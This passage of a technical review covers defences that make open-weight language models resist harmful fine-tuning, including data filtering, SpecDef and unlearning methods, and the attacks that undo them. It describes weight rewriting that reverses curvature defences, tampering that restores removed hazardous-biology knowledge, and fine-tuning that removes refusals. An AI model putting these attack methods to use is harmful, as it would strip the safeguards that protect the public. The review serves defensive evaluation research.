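For the attack, the researchers trained on the WMDP-bio questions themselves. They held out 100 of the 1,273 questions for testing and made one pass through the rest, which took 293 steps. They checked accuracy every 25 steps. Each result in the table is an average over three runs, except in the last column, which gives the median.

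| Model | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on held-out questions | Steps to 60% on training questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, as released | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered, slower form | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |
| Filtered, as released | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered, faster form | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |

The clearest result comes from the slower form of the unfiltered model, which had trained on all the biology that the filter removes. Its outputs at release were the same as the original unfiltered model's, but it took longer to recover than the filtered model did. Slow recovery in a test like this is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks the knowledge.

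The faster form of the filtered model matched the unfiltered model on the training questions. On held-out questions it closed about 60% of the gap, leaving a difference of six points. With only 100 questions, that difference could easily be due to chance.

Rosati and colleagues conclude from this, in their introduction, that the resistance in Deep Ignorance was an artifact of how the weights were written, and that filtering may have little or no effect once that is taken into account. Their experiment does not fully support this conclusion, because it compares a faster form of the filtered model with the unfiltered model as released. An attacker who can speed up one model can presumably speed up the other. By the researchers' own argument, the fair comparison is between the fastest version of each, but they did not test a faster form of the unfiltered model. Filtering might still have an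 advantage in that comparison.

It is also unclear how much biology the filtered model learned. Accuracy on the training questions partly reflects memorized answers, and the held-out score may partly reflect better guessing. O'Brien and colleagues found that three other models could answer 50% to 55% of WMDP-bio questions from the options alone. The filtered model's 54.0% is within that range. The retest kept the questions that the original study had dropped because models could answer them this way.

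Unlike the retest, the original attack used scientific papers, and it ran about 34 times as long. The retest used only plain gradient descent, at one learning rate. Its three runs differed only in the order of the training questions, so they don't show how much the result would vary between separately trained models. The retest shows that rewriting the weights can change the ranking in a short attack, but not how well the filtered model would resist a 10,000-step attack.

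Filtering probably caused the difference in recovery speed between the two models as released, since they have the same architecture and received the same amount of training. If so, the retest suggests that part of the protection came from the scale of certain weights, which an attacker can change with almost no effort, rather than from missing knowledge.

### What the result leaves standing

Rosati and colleagues later limit their conclusion to these runs and this training budget. They grant that filtering and unlearning can slow an attack, for instance by raising the initial loss, and object only to treating the absence of information as a guarantee. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that filtering was ten times as robust to hostile fine-tuning as a leading unlearning method. Tests on equivalent versions of a model could show how much of such an advantage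 an attacker can remove by rewriting the weights.

Kyle O'Brien, the first author of Deep Ignorance, has become more pessimistic for other reasons. In a post on LessWrong, O'Brien (2026) writes that filtering alone is not enough for open-weight models, because attackers can fine-tune them on the missing material or supply it in a prompt. O'Brien worries that the paper gave "a too rosy picture" of filtering and that companies now treat it as a robust solution. O'Brien does not mention the retest but shares the view of Rosati and colleagues that filtering does not provide a guarantee.

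A guarantee would require an upper bound on the attacker's progress during training. Rosati and colleagues instead prove a lower bound, which shows when an attack must succeed. If every step removes at least a fraction $r$ of the remaining loss, then at most $(1-r)^t$ of the initial loss remains after $t$ steps. For $r=5\%$, 90 steps are enough to remove 99% of it.

A certificate needs an upper limit on progress, such as the per-step limit $g$. That limit must also hold for any weights an attacker can reach by rewriting the model before the first step.

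## Slowing fine-tuning by reshaping the weights

A developer can try to limit an attacker's progress by giving the loss such sharp curvature that only tiny learning rates are stable. SpecDef (spectral deformation) does this by rewriting some of the weights in an equivalent form just before release. Rosati and colleagues introduced it in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, the February 2026 paper that also tested earlier defences at several learning rates. They say that SpecDef provably slows fine-tuning when nobody is trying to defeat it, but they also prove that an informed attacker can undo it fairly easily.

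### Curvature and the learning rate

Curvature measures how fast the gradient changes as the weights move. For a single weight $\theta$ with the loss $\tfrac12L(\theta-\theta_*)^2$, the curvature is $L$, and a gradient descent step with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies $\theta-\theta_*$ by $1-\eta L$. A learning rate of $1/L$ therefore reaches the minimum in one step. Between $1/L$ and $2/L$, the weight overshoots the minimum but still gets closer to it. Above $2/L$, each step moves the weight farther from the minimum, and training diverges.

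With several weights, the direction with the highest curvature limits the learning rate for all of them. Suppose the curvature is 1,000 in one direction and 1 in another. A constant learning rate has to stay below 0.002, so each step closes less than 0.2% of the remaining distance in the flatter direction, and closing 90% of the distance takes more than 1,150 steps. If the higher curvature were 10, it could take as few as 11 steps.

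With enough curvature, training is stable only at learning rates too low for the model to learn anything. Rosati and colleagues report that many language models fail to learn when the learning rate is below about $10^{-6}$.

### Enlarging singular values without changing the outputs

A weight matrix stretches its inputs by different factors in different directions. These factors are its singular values. A change in one layer passes through the matrices of other layers on its way to the output, so a matrix with large singular values can greatly magnify a small change made elsewhere. This shows up in the Hessian, the matrix of all second derivatives of the loss. Some blocks of the Hessian are products $ABC$, where $B$ is one of the model's weight matrices, and Rosati and colleagues prove that

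$$\sigma_{\max}(H)\ge q\,\sigma_{\max}(B),$$

where $\sigma_{\max}$ is the largest singular value. The factor $q$ is the product of one singular value of $A$, one of $C$, and two cosines, which measure how well the directions that the three matrices stretch line up. Enlarging $\sigma_{\max}(B)$ raises this lower limit on the curvature in proportion, unless the alignment is so poor that a cosine is zero.

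In the main experiments, SpecDef picks five layers at random and multiplies the 25 largest singular values in each by a factor $\alpha$. Using 25 rather than one makes good alignment more likely. SpecDef then inserts a second matrix that cancels the enlargement, so the outputs stay the same apart from rounding.

For example, with $\alpha=10{,}000$, SpecDef replaces a single weight of 1 with two weights, 10,000 and 0.0001, whose product is still 1. Under a squared loss, the curvature for the second weight is now $10{,}000^2=10^8$, so plain gradient descent is unstable at any learning rate above $2\times10^{-8}$. Adam scales its steps differently but has a similar problem. At a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, its first step changes the second weight by about $10^{-5}$, which the first weight multiplies by 10,000, changing the output by about 10%.

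The procedure takes under 15 seconds for ten layers of GPT-OSS-20B, OpenAI's open-weight model with 20 billion parameters. Scores on four ordinary benchmarks, including MMLU, changed by at most one point even at $\alpha=10^9$.

### What the iteration bounds prove

The claim that SpecDef provably slows training depends on two standard results from optimization theory. In both, $L$ is an upper limit on the curvature at any weights, $\theta_0$ stands for the released weights, and $\theta_*$ for weights where the gradient is zero. The first result covers gradient descent on any smooth loss and gives the number of steps for the gradient's length to fall to $\epsilon$ at some point in the run:

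$$k\ge\frac{(L\|\theta_0-\theta_*\|)^2}{\epsilon^2}.$$

The second covers Nesterov's accelerated method, which adds momentum. It assumes that the loss is also convex, and gives the number of steps to come within $\epsilon$ of the lowest loss:

$$k\ge\sqrt{\frac{2L\|\theta_0-\theta_*\|^2}{\epsilon}}-1.$$

Both step counts grow with $L$, which SpecDef raises. But the proofs only show that this many steps are enough, because the counts come from an upper bound on the remaining error. A particular run may finish far sooner. In the example with curvatures of 1,000 and 1, suppose the released weights are at distance 1 from the minimum, entirely in the steep direction. The first formula gives a million steps to reduce the gradient's length to 1, but a single step at a rate of 0.001 reaches the minimum exactly.

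Rosati and colleagues add that no method using only gradients can have a better rate than Nesterov's. This limit applies to the hardest loss functions with a given $L$, and they do not show that a language model's loss on hazardous text is among them.

The analysis also assumes that the learning rate never exceeds $1/L$, on the grounds that higher rates would diverge. This is reasonable for a constant rate, but an attacker can change the rate during training. In the same example, one step at a rate of 0.001 removes the error in the steep direction and a second step at a rate of 1 removes the error in the flat direction, so training takes two steps instead of more than 1,150. This would not work as neatly on a language model, which has far more directions, but a certificate would have to rule out recovery under every schedule in $F$. The iteration bounds therefore explain why SpecDef should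 slow typical training, but they don't give a minimum recovery time.

### Divergence in the tests

The experiments are stronger than the theory. Rosati and colleagues tested relearning on a version of Llama 3.1 8B that had unlearned hazardous biology through a method called ELM. Without SpecDef, the model's WMDP-bio accuracy passed 60% after 26 to 120 steps, depending on the learning rate. With $\alpha$ at 2,500 or more, every run diverged before reaching that accuracy. At $\alpha=10{,}000$, the runs ended with an average accuracy of 19% to 22%, slightly below chance.

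They repeated the test with three optimizers that adapt to the curvature or the geometry of the weights: Sophia, AdaHessian and Muon. They also trained Llama to comply with harmful requests, and attacked GPT-OSS-20B by training a small set of added parameters. The table shows the smallest multiplier they tried at which all runs diverged at every learning rate.

| Attack | Learning rates | Multiplier $\alpha$ |
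|---|---|---|
| Llama, hazardous biology, AdamW | $10^{-6}$ to $3\times10^{-5}$ | 2,500 |
| Llama, hazardous biology, Sophia | $5\times10^{-6}$ to $2\times10^{-5}$ | 1,000 |
| Llama, hazardous biology, AdaHessian | $10^{-6}$ to $5\times10^{-6}$ | 10,000 |
| Llama, hazardous biology, Muon | $10^{-5}$ to $5\times10^{-5}$ | 100,000 |
| Llama, harmful requests, AdamW | $10^{-6}$ to $3\times10^{-5}$ | 1,000,000 |
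| GPT-OSS-20B, added parameters | $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-3}$ | 10,000 |

The necessary multiplier varies a thousandfold, and a multiplier that is too small can help the attacker. At the lowest learning rate, Llama without SpecDef took 293 steps to reach a harmfulness score of 60%. With $\alpha=1{,}000$, it took 33 steps on average, and all three runs ended above 60%. For GPT-OSS-20B, the number of steps fell from 580 to 16. Larger singular values also produce larger gradients, which speed up training while it stays stable. A developer could choose a multiplier well above those in the table, since ordinary benchmark scores hardly change.

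In these experiments, a run counts as diverged when the model's perplexity doubles, meaning its average loss per token has risen by about 0.69. Divergence counts as a success for the defence because the model has become less useful, but a damaged model can still violate the strict bound. In the runs with $\alpha=1{,}000$ just described, at least one Llama model and at least one GPT-OSS model diverged while scoring above 60%. The distinction matters less for hazardous biology, where accuracy was close to guessing in most of the diverged runs.

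SpecDef also gives up trainability completely, because it blocks harmless fine-tuning as well.

### An informed attacker's cost

Rosati and colleagues then prove a limit on their own method and others like it. They show that if the inputs are bounded and the other parts of the network have bounded slopes and curvature, a developer can raise curvature without limit only through the weight matrices. An attacker who knows this can reverse the increase in their singular values, reducing the largest from $M$ to $M^{1/k}$ with a model about $k$ times larger.

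A higher multiplier therefore helps the defender very little. Raising $M$ from $10^6$ to $10^{12}$ only doubles the $k$ needed to bring the largest singular value down to a given level.

They tested this on SmolLM2-360M, a small model whose refusal training an attacker can normally undo within 10 steps. With every layer reshaped, the attack required a model about 4 times larger for $\alpha=10^5$, 6 times for $10^6$ and 10 times for $10^7$. At $10^7$, each training step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7, and the attack needed 9.3 GB of memory, which many consumer graphics cards have. For Llama 3.1 8B, they had only enough computing power to test a single reshaped layer. The attack got past even $\alpha=10^9$ in that test, and the hazardous knowledge returned within 30 steps.

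SpecDef can therefore support a certificate for the strict bound only if $F$ excludes attacks that restructure the model before training it, and nobody can prevent such attacks once the weights are public. If $F$ includes them, the number of steps can fall back to roughly that of an untreated model, though each step takes more compute. For a model that normally recovers in 33 steps, a tenfold increase in compute per step is equivalent to 330 ordinary steps. The theorem also gives only an amount of compute that is enough to reverse the defense, so a reversal that takes less may exist. SpecDef is not designed to hide its changes to the weights.

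Rosati and colleagues conclude more broadly that every method of lengthening recovery time is open to this attack, but the theorem covers only methods that raise curvature. They rely on earlier research and experience to rule out the alternatives, such as moving the weights farther from any solution or trapping training in a bad minimum. They therefore recommend SpecDef for preventing accidental harm, and suggest that protection against determined attackers will have to come from other measures, such as hardware checks or encryption.

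They also suggested confining the slowdown to particular kinds of data. This could make the model trainable on harmless data again. *Distribution-specific curvature control with finite-sample guarantees for open-weight safety*, a follow-up from July 2026, takes up that idea, as its title indicates. In October, Rosati and colleagues described the February and July papers together as giving convergence guarantees under specified attack assumptions. If the newer method also works by enlarging singular values, the limit theorem should apply to it too.

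### Relearning delay as an area

Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, measure resistance over the whole course of relearning instead of counting steps to a threshold. Let $\Phi(\theta_t)$ be the model's error on the forget set after $t$ steps of relearning, and $\Phi_*$ the error once relearning is complete. The delay is the area between the two:

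$$\text{RCD}=\int_0^\infty\big[\Phi(\theta_t)-\Phi_*\big]\,dt.$$

In practice they add up the differences over a fixed number of steps.

The area between a model's loss curve and its final loss can be large because the model relearns slowly or just because its starting loss is high. Suppose one model starts 10 above its final loss and halves the gap at every step, while another starts 1 above and closes 5% of the remaining gap at every step. The gaps sum to 20 for both models, but the first comes within 0.1 of its final loss in 7 steps and the second takes 45.

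For gradient descent on a smooth, strongly convex loss, which has a single minimum and curves upward in every direction, Tran and Woo prove that

$$0\le\text{RCD}\le\frac{\beta}{\mu}\big(\mathcal{L}(\theta)-\mathcal{L}_*\big),$$

where $\beta$ and $\mu$ are limits on the highest and lowest curvature. They read the upper limit as the worst case of a relearning attack, because it shows how much effort guarantees success. For a defender, though, the worst case is the fastest recovery, and there the theorem offers only zero. With curvatures of 1,000 and 1 and a starting loss 0.5 above the minimum, the upper limit is 500. If all the error is in the steep direction, one step finishes the job, and the delay is 0.5.

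Tran and Woo's unlearning method is designed to raise the upper limit. At every step it trains on the retain set, increases the loss on the forget set, and moves the weights slightly toward random values. On image classifiers, this gave long relearning delays while keeping accuracy close to that of a retrained reference. They also added these changes to two existing methods for removing nudity from the image generator Stable Diffusion, using Adam instead of gradient descent. The delays for all six resulting variants were 1% to 5% shorter than those for the methods they were based on, which Tran and Woo attribute to Adam's dynamics. They did not test language models.

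### A lower limit that depends on the gradients

In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) make the same objection to earlier theory, that a slowly falling upper bound does not prevent fast progress. They argue that a high condition number ($\kappa=\sigma_{\max}/\sigma_{\min}$, the ratio of the highest curvature to the lowest) is not enough, because the loss can still fall quickly if the gradients are large. This fits SpecDef's results at small multipliers.

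They also prove a lower limit on the loss that remains during training, which is the direction a certificate needs. It assumes a strongly convex loss and gradient descent on the full dataset. When $\kappa$ is very large and the learning rate is not extremely low, it comes close to

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta_t)\ge\mathcal{L}(\theta_0)-\eta\sum_{i=0}^{t-1}\|\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta_i)\|^2.$$

The sum in the published theorem leaves out the gradient at the released weights. The theorem can't hold in that form, because a run that starts in the steep direction can reach the minimum in one step. The inequality holds if the sum includes that gradient.

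If the gradient's length never exceeds $G$, each step at learning rate $\eta$ lowers the loss by at most $\eta G^2$. With $\eta = 10^{-5}$, lowering the loss by 1 takes at least 1,000 steps if $G=10$, but could take as few as 10 if $G=100$. If the loss is measured on the forbidden text itself, $\eta G^2$ could serve as the per-step limit $g$.

$G$ has to hold throughout the attack, but a developer can only shape the gradients at release. Rosati and colleagues note in their October paper that a certificate would also have to control how a model's response to weight changes evolves during training. A language model's loss also isn't strongly convex, and attackers usually train on small batches.

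Nguyen and colleagues derive a method called BECON from this theory. One part of its training objective takes a small step in the direction that most improves the model on harmful data, and penalizes the improvement. Like the SAM defence, this favours a region where the gradient is small, which they call a plateau. The other part increases $\kappa$, estimating the curvature from the gradients of small groups of examples, which takes little compute.

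BECON was tested on Zephyr 7B as an addition to NPO unlearning. After three passes of relearning, WMDP-bio accuracy had risen from 26% to 51% with NPO alone but was still 26% with BECON added. With 60 relearning examples, accuracy was 63% with NPO alone and 36% with BECON added. Fan and colleagues had also measured 63% for NPO alone with 60 examples, and 55% with SAM added. If the two set-ups are comparable, BECON appears to limit relearning more than SAM does.

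The protection again depends on the attacker's settings. When Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned a BECON-protected Llama 2 7B on harmful instructions, a moderation model flagged 1% of its answers to malicious prompts after 5 passes, 27% after 20 and 50% after 50. Raising the learning rate from $10^{-5}$ to $5\times10^{-5}$ increased the flagged share from 1% to 34%. At $5\times10^{-4}$, the flagged share was between 52% and 55% for each of the models protected by BECON, TAR and representation noising.

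## Checking the bound on a large model

To show that a released model meets the bound, a developer has to rule out a violation on every prompt after every procedure in the fine-tuning class. The most direct check is to fine-tune the model in many different ways and sample answers from each result. This soon takes a great deal of compute and still leaves most of the class untested.

### The cost of sampling

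If none of $N$ samples contains a forbidden output, the Clopper-Pearson upper bound on the probability of such an output is about $3/N$ at 95% confidence. Showing that the probability is below $\tau=10^{-6}$ therefore takes about 3 million samples for each prompt.

That covers only one model. Suppose the developer fine-tunes with every combination of ten datasets, five learning rates, three optimizers and three random seeds. This produces 450 models and requires 1.35 billion samples per prompt, or 270 billion tokens at 200 tokens per answer. Generating a token takes roughly a third as much compute as training on one, so checking a single prompt takes about as much compute as training the model on 90 billion tokens.

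Even this is too few samples to be 95% confident in all 450 limits at once, because each limit has its own 5% chance of being wrong. That requires about 9.1 million samples per model, or 4.1 billion in total.

If no attack succeeded, the result would cover only the points on the grid. An attack can still succeed at settings between those points, as TAR's failures at untested learning rates showed. Published tests use much smaller grids than this one. Tamirisa and colleagues, for example, ran fewer than 30 attacks.

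Finding a violation can take far fewer samples than confirming the bound. If one of the fine-tuned models produces the forbidden output once in 1,000 answers, 3,000 samples from it have a 95% chance of including that output at least once. A single forbidden output in the first 50,000 samples is enough to reject a claimed bound of $10^{-6}$ with 95% confidence.

For one known string, the developer can skip sampling and calculate the probability exactly by running one pass through each of the 450 models. But this does not cover paraphrases, which together can be far more likely than any one wording.

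Adding up the probabilities of any list of forbidden texts gives a lower limit on the total probability of forbidden texts, because the list may be incomplete. An upper limit requires counting every forbidden text, and even a short passage can have too many versions to list. The developer could instead list harmless answers, whose probabilities would have to add up to more than 0.999999, but neither list is practical for open-ended answers.

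### How little the probability may change

A proof could avoid sampling by limiting how fast the log-probability changes as the weights move. Let $p(\theta)$ be the probability of forbidden content on some prompt, and suppose that $\log p$ never rises by more than $L$ per unit of distance anywhere in the region that fine-tuning can reach. Then

$$\log p(\theta_t)\le\log p(\theta_0)+L\,\|\theta_t-\theta_0\|,$$

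where $\theta_0$ stands for the released weights and $\theta_t$ for the weights after $t$ steps.

In a model with 8 billion parameters, an Adam-like step at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ is about 0.9 long. A thousand such steps in the same direction cover a distance of about 894. If a probability starts at $10^{-6}$ and must stay below $10^{-3}$, $\log p$ can rise by less than 6.9, so $L$ has to be below $6.9/894$, or about 0.008.

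A proof has to allow for the worst case, even though real training runs rarely move in a straight line. If the steps pointed in unrelated directions, the distance would be only about 28, and $L$ could be as high as 0.24, but an attacker who trains toward one goal will produce steps that point partly in the same direction. Adam can also move a single weight several times farther than the learning rate in one step, which would lower the permitted $L$ further.

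Every successful attack puts a lower limit on $L$. Suppose 16 steps at this learning rate raise the probability of a forbidden output from one in a million to one in two. The log-probability then rises by 13.1 while the weights move a distance of at most 14.3. $L$ must therefore be at least 0.9, which is over a hundred times too large.

The size of the region is also a problem. After 1,000 steps, every weight may have moved by 0.01, which is half its value if a typical weight is 0.02. If any set of weights within that distance produces the output more than once in 1,000 answers, no small enough $L$ exists, even if no actual attack would reach those weights. A proof could avoid this problem by describing the reachable region more precisely than as a ball around the released weights.

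Tests of the released model's outputs cannot supply $L$. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (2026) proves that two models can behave identically on every prompt even when one harmless training step would make only one of them misbehave. The construction inserts a matrix and its inverse, which cancel out until training changes them, much as in SpecDef. The researchers also trained a model to fail in this way, but they do not say that ordinary training produces such models.

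### Bounding every model that training can reach

*Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) calculates a region guaranteed to contain every set of weights that training could produce if someone altered part of the data. The faster version of the method stores a lower and an upper bound for each weight. At every training step, it computes bounds on the model's activations, then the gradients, and then the updated weights.

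For example, if $y=2x_1-3x_2$ and both inputs lie between 0 and 1, then $y$ lies between $-3$ and 2. This arithmetic does not account for how quantities depend on one another. A weight minus itself is always zero, but if the weight lies between $-1$ and 1, the arithmetic gives a range from $-2$ to 2. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026) therefore describes such ranges as sound but generally loose, meaning that they include every possible value but usually many impossible ones too. The looseness builds up over a training run.

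A slower version treats the entire training run as one optimization problem and can find the exact range of each weight. Sosnin and colleagues tried it on a classifier with 10 parameters and 128 training examples, one of which might have the wrong label. The exact ranges had a total width of 15.3 and took 54 minutes to compute. The fast version took two seconds, but its ranges were 22 times as wide.

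The experiments on larger models used only the fast version. One trained a network with a single hidden layer of 50 neurons to predict household electricity use. In that experiment, wider and deeper networks generally had weaker guarantees. Another trained a classifier of film reviews on representations from the language model GPT-2, and the guarantee covers only that classifier.

An experiment on eye scans comes closest to the strict bound, because it guarantees a result after fine-tuning for every attack in a stated class. The researchers fine-tuned the last layer of a small image classifier on batches of 6,000 scans, some of which an attacker could mislabel. With up to about 600 wrong labels per batch, they could still guarantee that the model would be at least as accurate as it was before fine-tuning. The strict bound would have to hold for an attacker who picks all the data and trains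 all the layers.

The exact version needs a separate copy of every weight for each training step, which makes 8 trillion variables for 8 billion parameters and 1,000 steps. It also cannot exactly represent the loss that language models normally use.

The fast version needs only two numbers per weight, so the width of the ranges is a bigger obstacle than storage. If each weight may have moved by up to 0.01 in either direction, each output of a layer with 4,096 inputs of size 1 could be off by up to about 41 in either direction. The next layer widens the range again, and by the end of the model the ranges would allow almost any probability.

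### Auditing a claimed $\varepsilon$

The bound holds only if no procedure in $F$ can raise the generation probability above $\tau$. A single successful attempt therefore disproves it, but no number of failed attempts can prove it. The same is true of the $\varepsilon$ in certified unlearning, which limits how far the distribution of unlearned models may differ from that of retrained ones. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, July 2026) presents a test that can show when a claimed $\varepsilon$ is too small.

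The auditor divides the candidate forget set into batches and repeats four steps:

1. choose half of the batches at random and train a model on them together with the retain set;
2. unlearn the chosen batches;
3. guess from the unlearned model which batches it was trained on, with the option of skipping uncertain ones;
4. count the correct guesses.

The auditor guesses using membership inference, a way to test for signs that a model was trained on a particular example. They compare the model's confidence on each example with the confidence measured in earlier runs with and without that example. After perfect unlearning, half of the guesses would be right on average.

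A higher success rate gives a lower limit on $\varepsilon$. In the simplest case there are two batches, and training used one of them. With $\delta=0$, the certificate allows a correct guess with probability at most

$$\frac{e^{2\varepsilon}}{1+e^{2\varepsilon}},$$

which is 88% for $\varepsilon=1$. An auditor who is reliably right 95% of the time has therefore refuted a claim of $\varepsilon=1$.

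The researchers tried this on a small classifier for CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 classes, with a random sample of 4,500 images to forget. They also tested a small network that predicts the next character in Shakespeare's plays, which had to forget 33 of 300 roles. The table shows the lower limits on $\varepsilon$ at 95% confidence.

| Method | CIFAR-100 | Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 81.5 | 16.1 |
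| Gradient ascent on the forget set, then fine-tuning on the retain set | 79.5 | 0.17 |
| Newton step with noise | 142.5 | 4.2 |
| Certified noisy fine-tuning | about 0 | not tested |

An $\varepsilon$ of 79.5 allows probabilities to differ by a factor of about $10^{34}$, so the first three methods offer no useful guarantee on CIFAR-100. According to the audit, the proof for the Newton method assumes a convex loss, but this network's loss is not convex. The test is valuable here because it detects a guarantee applied where its assumptions don't hold.

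A low result is much harder to interpret. Gradient ascent scored 0.17 on Shakespeare but did very badly on CIFAR-100, so a method can look private in one setting and not in another. For certified noisy fine-tuning, the limit stayed near zero even when the researchers set the claimed $\varepsilon$ to 100,000, a value that would permit almost any leakage. The true $\varepsilon$ may have been far lower than claimed, or the auditor may have missed most of the leakage.

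They tested this on simpler, convex problems, where the audit should be more accurate. The audit gave a lower limit of 2.5 for a certified $\varepsilon$ of 10 in one problem, and 2.3 for a certified $\varepsilon$ of 100 in another. It can therefore miss a large part of the $\varepsilon$ that a certificate allows.

The main version also assumes $\delta=0$, but practical certificates allow a small positive $\delta$. A result slightly above the claimed $\varepsilon$ would therefore not refute such a certificate, though $\delta$ is unlikely to explain values around 80.

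All of this requires repeated training. For the methods without a certificate, the audit used 50 runs to establish what the two cases look like and 10 more to test the guesses. For certified noisy fine-tuning, it divided the images into six batches, which gives 20 ways of choosing three. With 50 preparatory runs for each choice and 100 test runs, the total was 1,100 rounds of training and unlearning. Fewer runs weaken the result. A simpler audit that compares pairs of models returned a limit of zero after 10 runs, even when every guess was right. Developers of large language models can rarely afford to retrain even one reference model.

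### Trying the worst case on gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released the open-weight models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it fine-tuned the larger one to be as dangerous as possible. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes this work. The researchers imagined a skilled attacker who had a computing budget of at least a million dollars but could not train a comparable model from scratch.

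They mainly used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. They first rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests, which brought refusals close to zero without harming its general ability. For biology, they then trained it to use a web browser and gave it a mix of public and private datasets, including the WMDP questions. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 hacking challenges.

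The biology results show that a test at release can reveal little about what a model can do after fine-tuning. On long-form questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. After fine-tuning, it scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%, though it still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols.

Wallace and colleagues compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with OpenAI o3, which OpenAI had rated below its "High" risk level. It beat o3 by one point on one of four internal biology tests and did worse on the rest. On outside tests by the nonprofit SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1, another open-weight model. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

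After fine-tuning, the model's score on professional-level hacking challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error, and no model completed the simulated network attacks without hints. The researchers estimated that solving 75% of the professional-level challenges would take 367 attempts per challenge. An attacker who can check the results automatically might well make that many attempts.

This is a much more demanding test than a few hundred steps of fine-tuning, but it doesn't test the strict bound. It compares the model's average scores with those of other models and sets no threshold $\tau$ for particular outputs. Finding that a release adds little to what attackers already have may justify the release even if the model can produce harmful content.

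Wallace and colleagues also list reasons why a real attacker might do better. They used small training sets, gave the model simple tools, and did not retrain it on the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out. An attacker could also wait for better data and training methods, because downloaded copies of the model remain available.

Such tests are still unusual. Casper and colleagues wrote in 2026 that gpt-oss was the only leading open-weight model they knew of whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning before release.

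### Small changes to the attack

A failed attack is weak evidence of safety if a slightly different one would have worked. Qi, Wei and colleagues repeated the published tests of representation noising and TAR in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). For representation noising, they kept the original model, data, code and settings but shuffled the training examples. The original code used a fixed order, so its attack had no randomness. Trying several random seeds was enough to make both defences fail.

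Other small changes made the defences look much weaker, including using different software for the same training procedure, slightly adjusting the fine-tuning settings, and changing the wording around the test questions. Qi and colleagues found these failures without widening the fine-tuning class beyond the kinds of attack that the two defences were supposed to withstand.

They recommend that developers limit their claims to a clearly described attacker. A TL-15 rating on a safe means that it withstands an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. A claim about $F$ works the same way, but a software attacker can repeat the attempt thousands of times on identical copies.

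Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, changed only how long the attack lasted. They applied six defences to four models and fine-tuned each defended model on 9,000 harmful examples for three passes, at each of three learning rates. All 72 runs ended with a model more harmful than the one at release, by an average of 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Counting any rise in harmfulness as a failure is strict, and some defences held up better than others. One kept harmfulness low on Zephyr 7B throughout the attack, and some other models became harmful only as they lost general ability. But on Llama 3.1 8B at the highest learning rate, every defended model's harmfulness ended within 0.013 of the undefended model's. The researchers recommend doubling the attacker's steps to see whether the result changes, a check taken from earlier security research.

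Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, varied the kind of attack instead. They made 65 unlearned versions of Llama 3 8B and tried 11 attacks on them. Five attacks searched for prompts that bring the knowledge back, and six altered the model's activations or weights. The table gives accuracy on WMDP-bio for some of the methods and a score out of 10 for the released model's ordinary conversation.

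| Method | At release | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering attack | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 7.6 |
| Representation rerouting (a form of circuit breaking) | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
| GradDiff | 25% | 27% | 67% | 1.3 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |

Tampering restored almost all the knowledge that representation rerouting was meant to remove, although the method would have looked nearly perfect in tests that used only prompts. Che and colleagues found that 16 fine-tuning steps were enough to undo leading unlearning methods. TAR resisted tampering best, but it scored too low on conversation to meet any reasonable requirement to preserve usefulness.

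Three underlying patterns accounted for 89% of the variation in how well the 11 attacks worked on the different models, so some of the attacks are partly redundant. A developer could test more efficiently by dropping the redundant ones and using the compute for other attacks. But patterns among known attacks do not limit what a new one can do. Che and colleagues note that the worst behaviour found by testing prompts is only a lower limit on the true worst case, and the same is true of fine-tuning tests.

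*TamperBench* (2026) collects attacks and defences in one toolkit and measures harmfulness and general ability afterwards, which should make results easier to compare. Casper and colleagues think exhaustive testing would take too much computation, and say that researchers do not yet know which settings they can safely leave out. Papers that introduce a defence often report resistance to thousands of fine-tuning examples or more. In attacks by other researchers, the longest resistance that Casper and colleagues knew of was several hundred fine-tuning steps.

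### Predicting relearning without an attack

Developers could avoid many of these fine-tuning runs by calculating a score from the weights. The simplest score is the distance between the original and the unlearned weights, because unlearned image classifiers resisted relearning better when their weights had moved farther. In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) object that random damage also moves the weights a long way. Their score, the forget-retain alignment gap (FRAG), measures where the changes are.

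For a weight $W_{ij}$, let $x_j^f$ and $x_j^r$ be the strength of its input on forget-set and retain-set text. The weight matters more for the forgotten content if

$$\mathcal{F}_{ij}=|W_{ij}|\,\frac{x_j^f}{x_j^r}$$

is large. The opposite ratio gives $\mathcal{R}_{ij}$, its importance for the retained content. With $D$ for the squared changes made by unlearning,

$$\text{FRAG}=\cos(\mathcal{F},D)-\cos(\mathcal{R},D),$$

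where the cosine measures how well two patterns match. A high score means that unlearning changed the weights used for the forgotten content and left the others alone.

This should help because the gradient for a weight is proportional to its input. If an input is zero throughout the retain set, fine-tuning on that set cannot change the weight, so the unlearning there survives. The argument is weaker against an attacker who also trains on forgotten text, because that text activates the input again.

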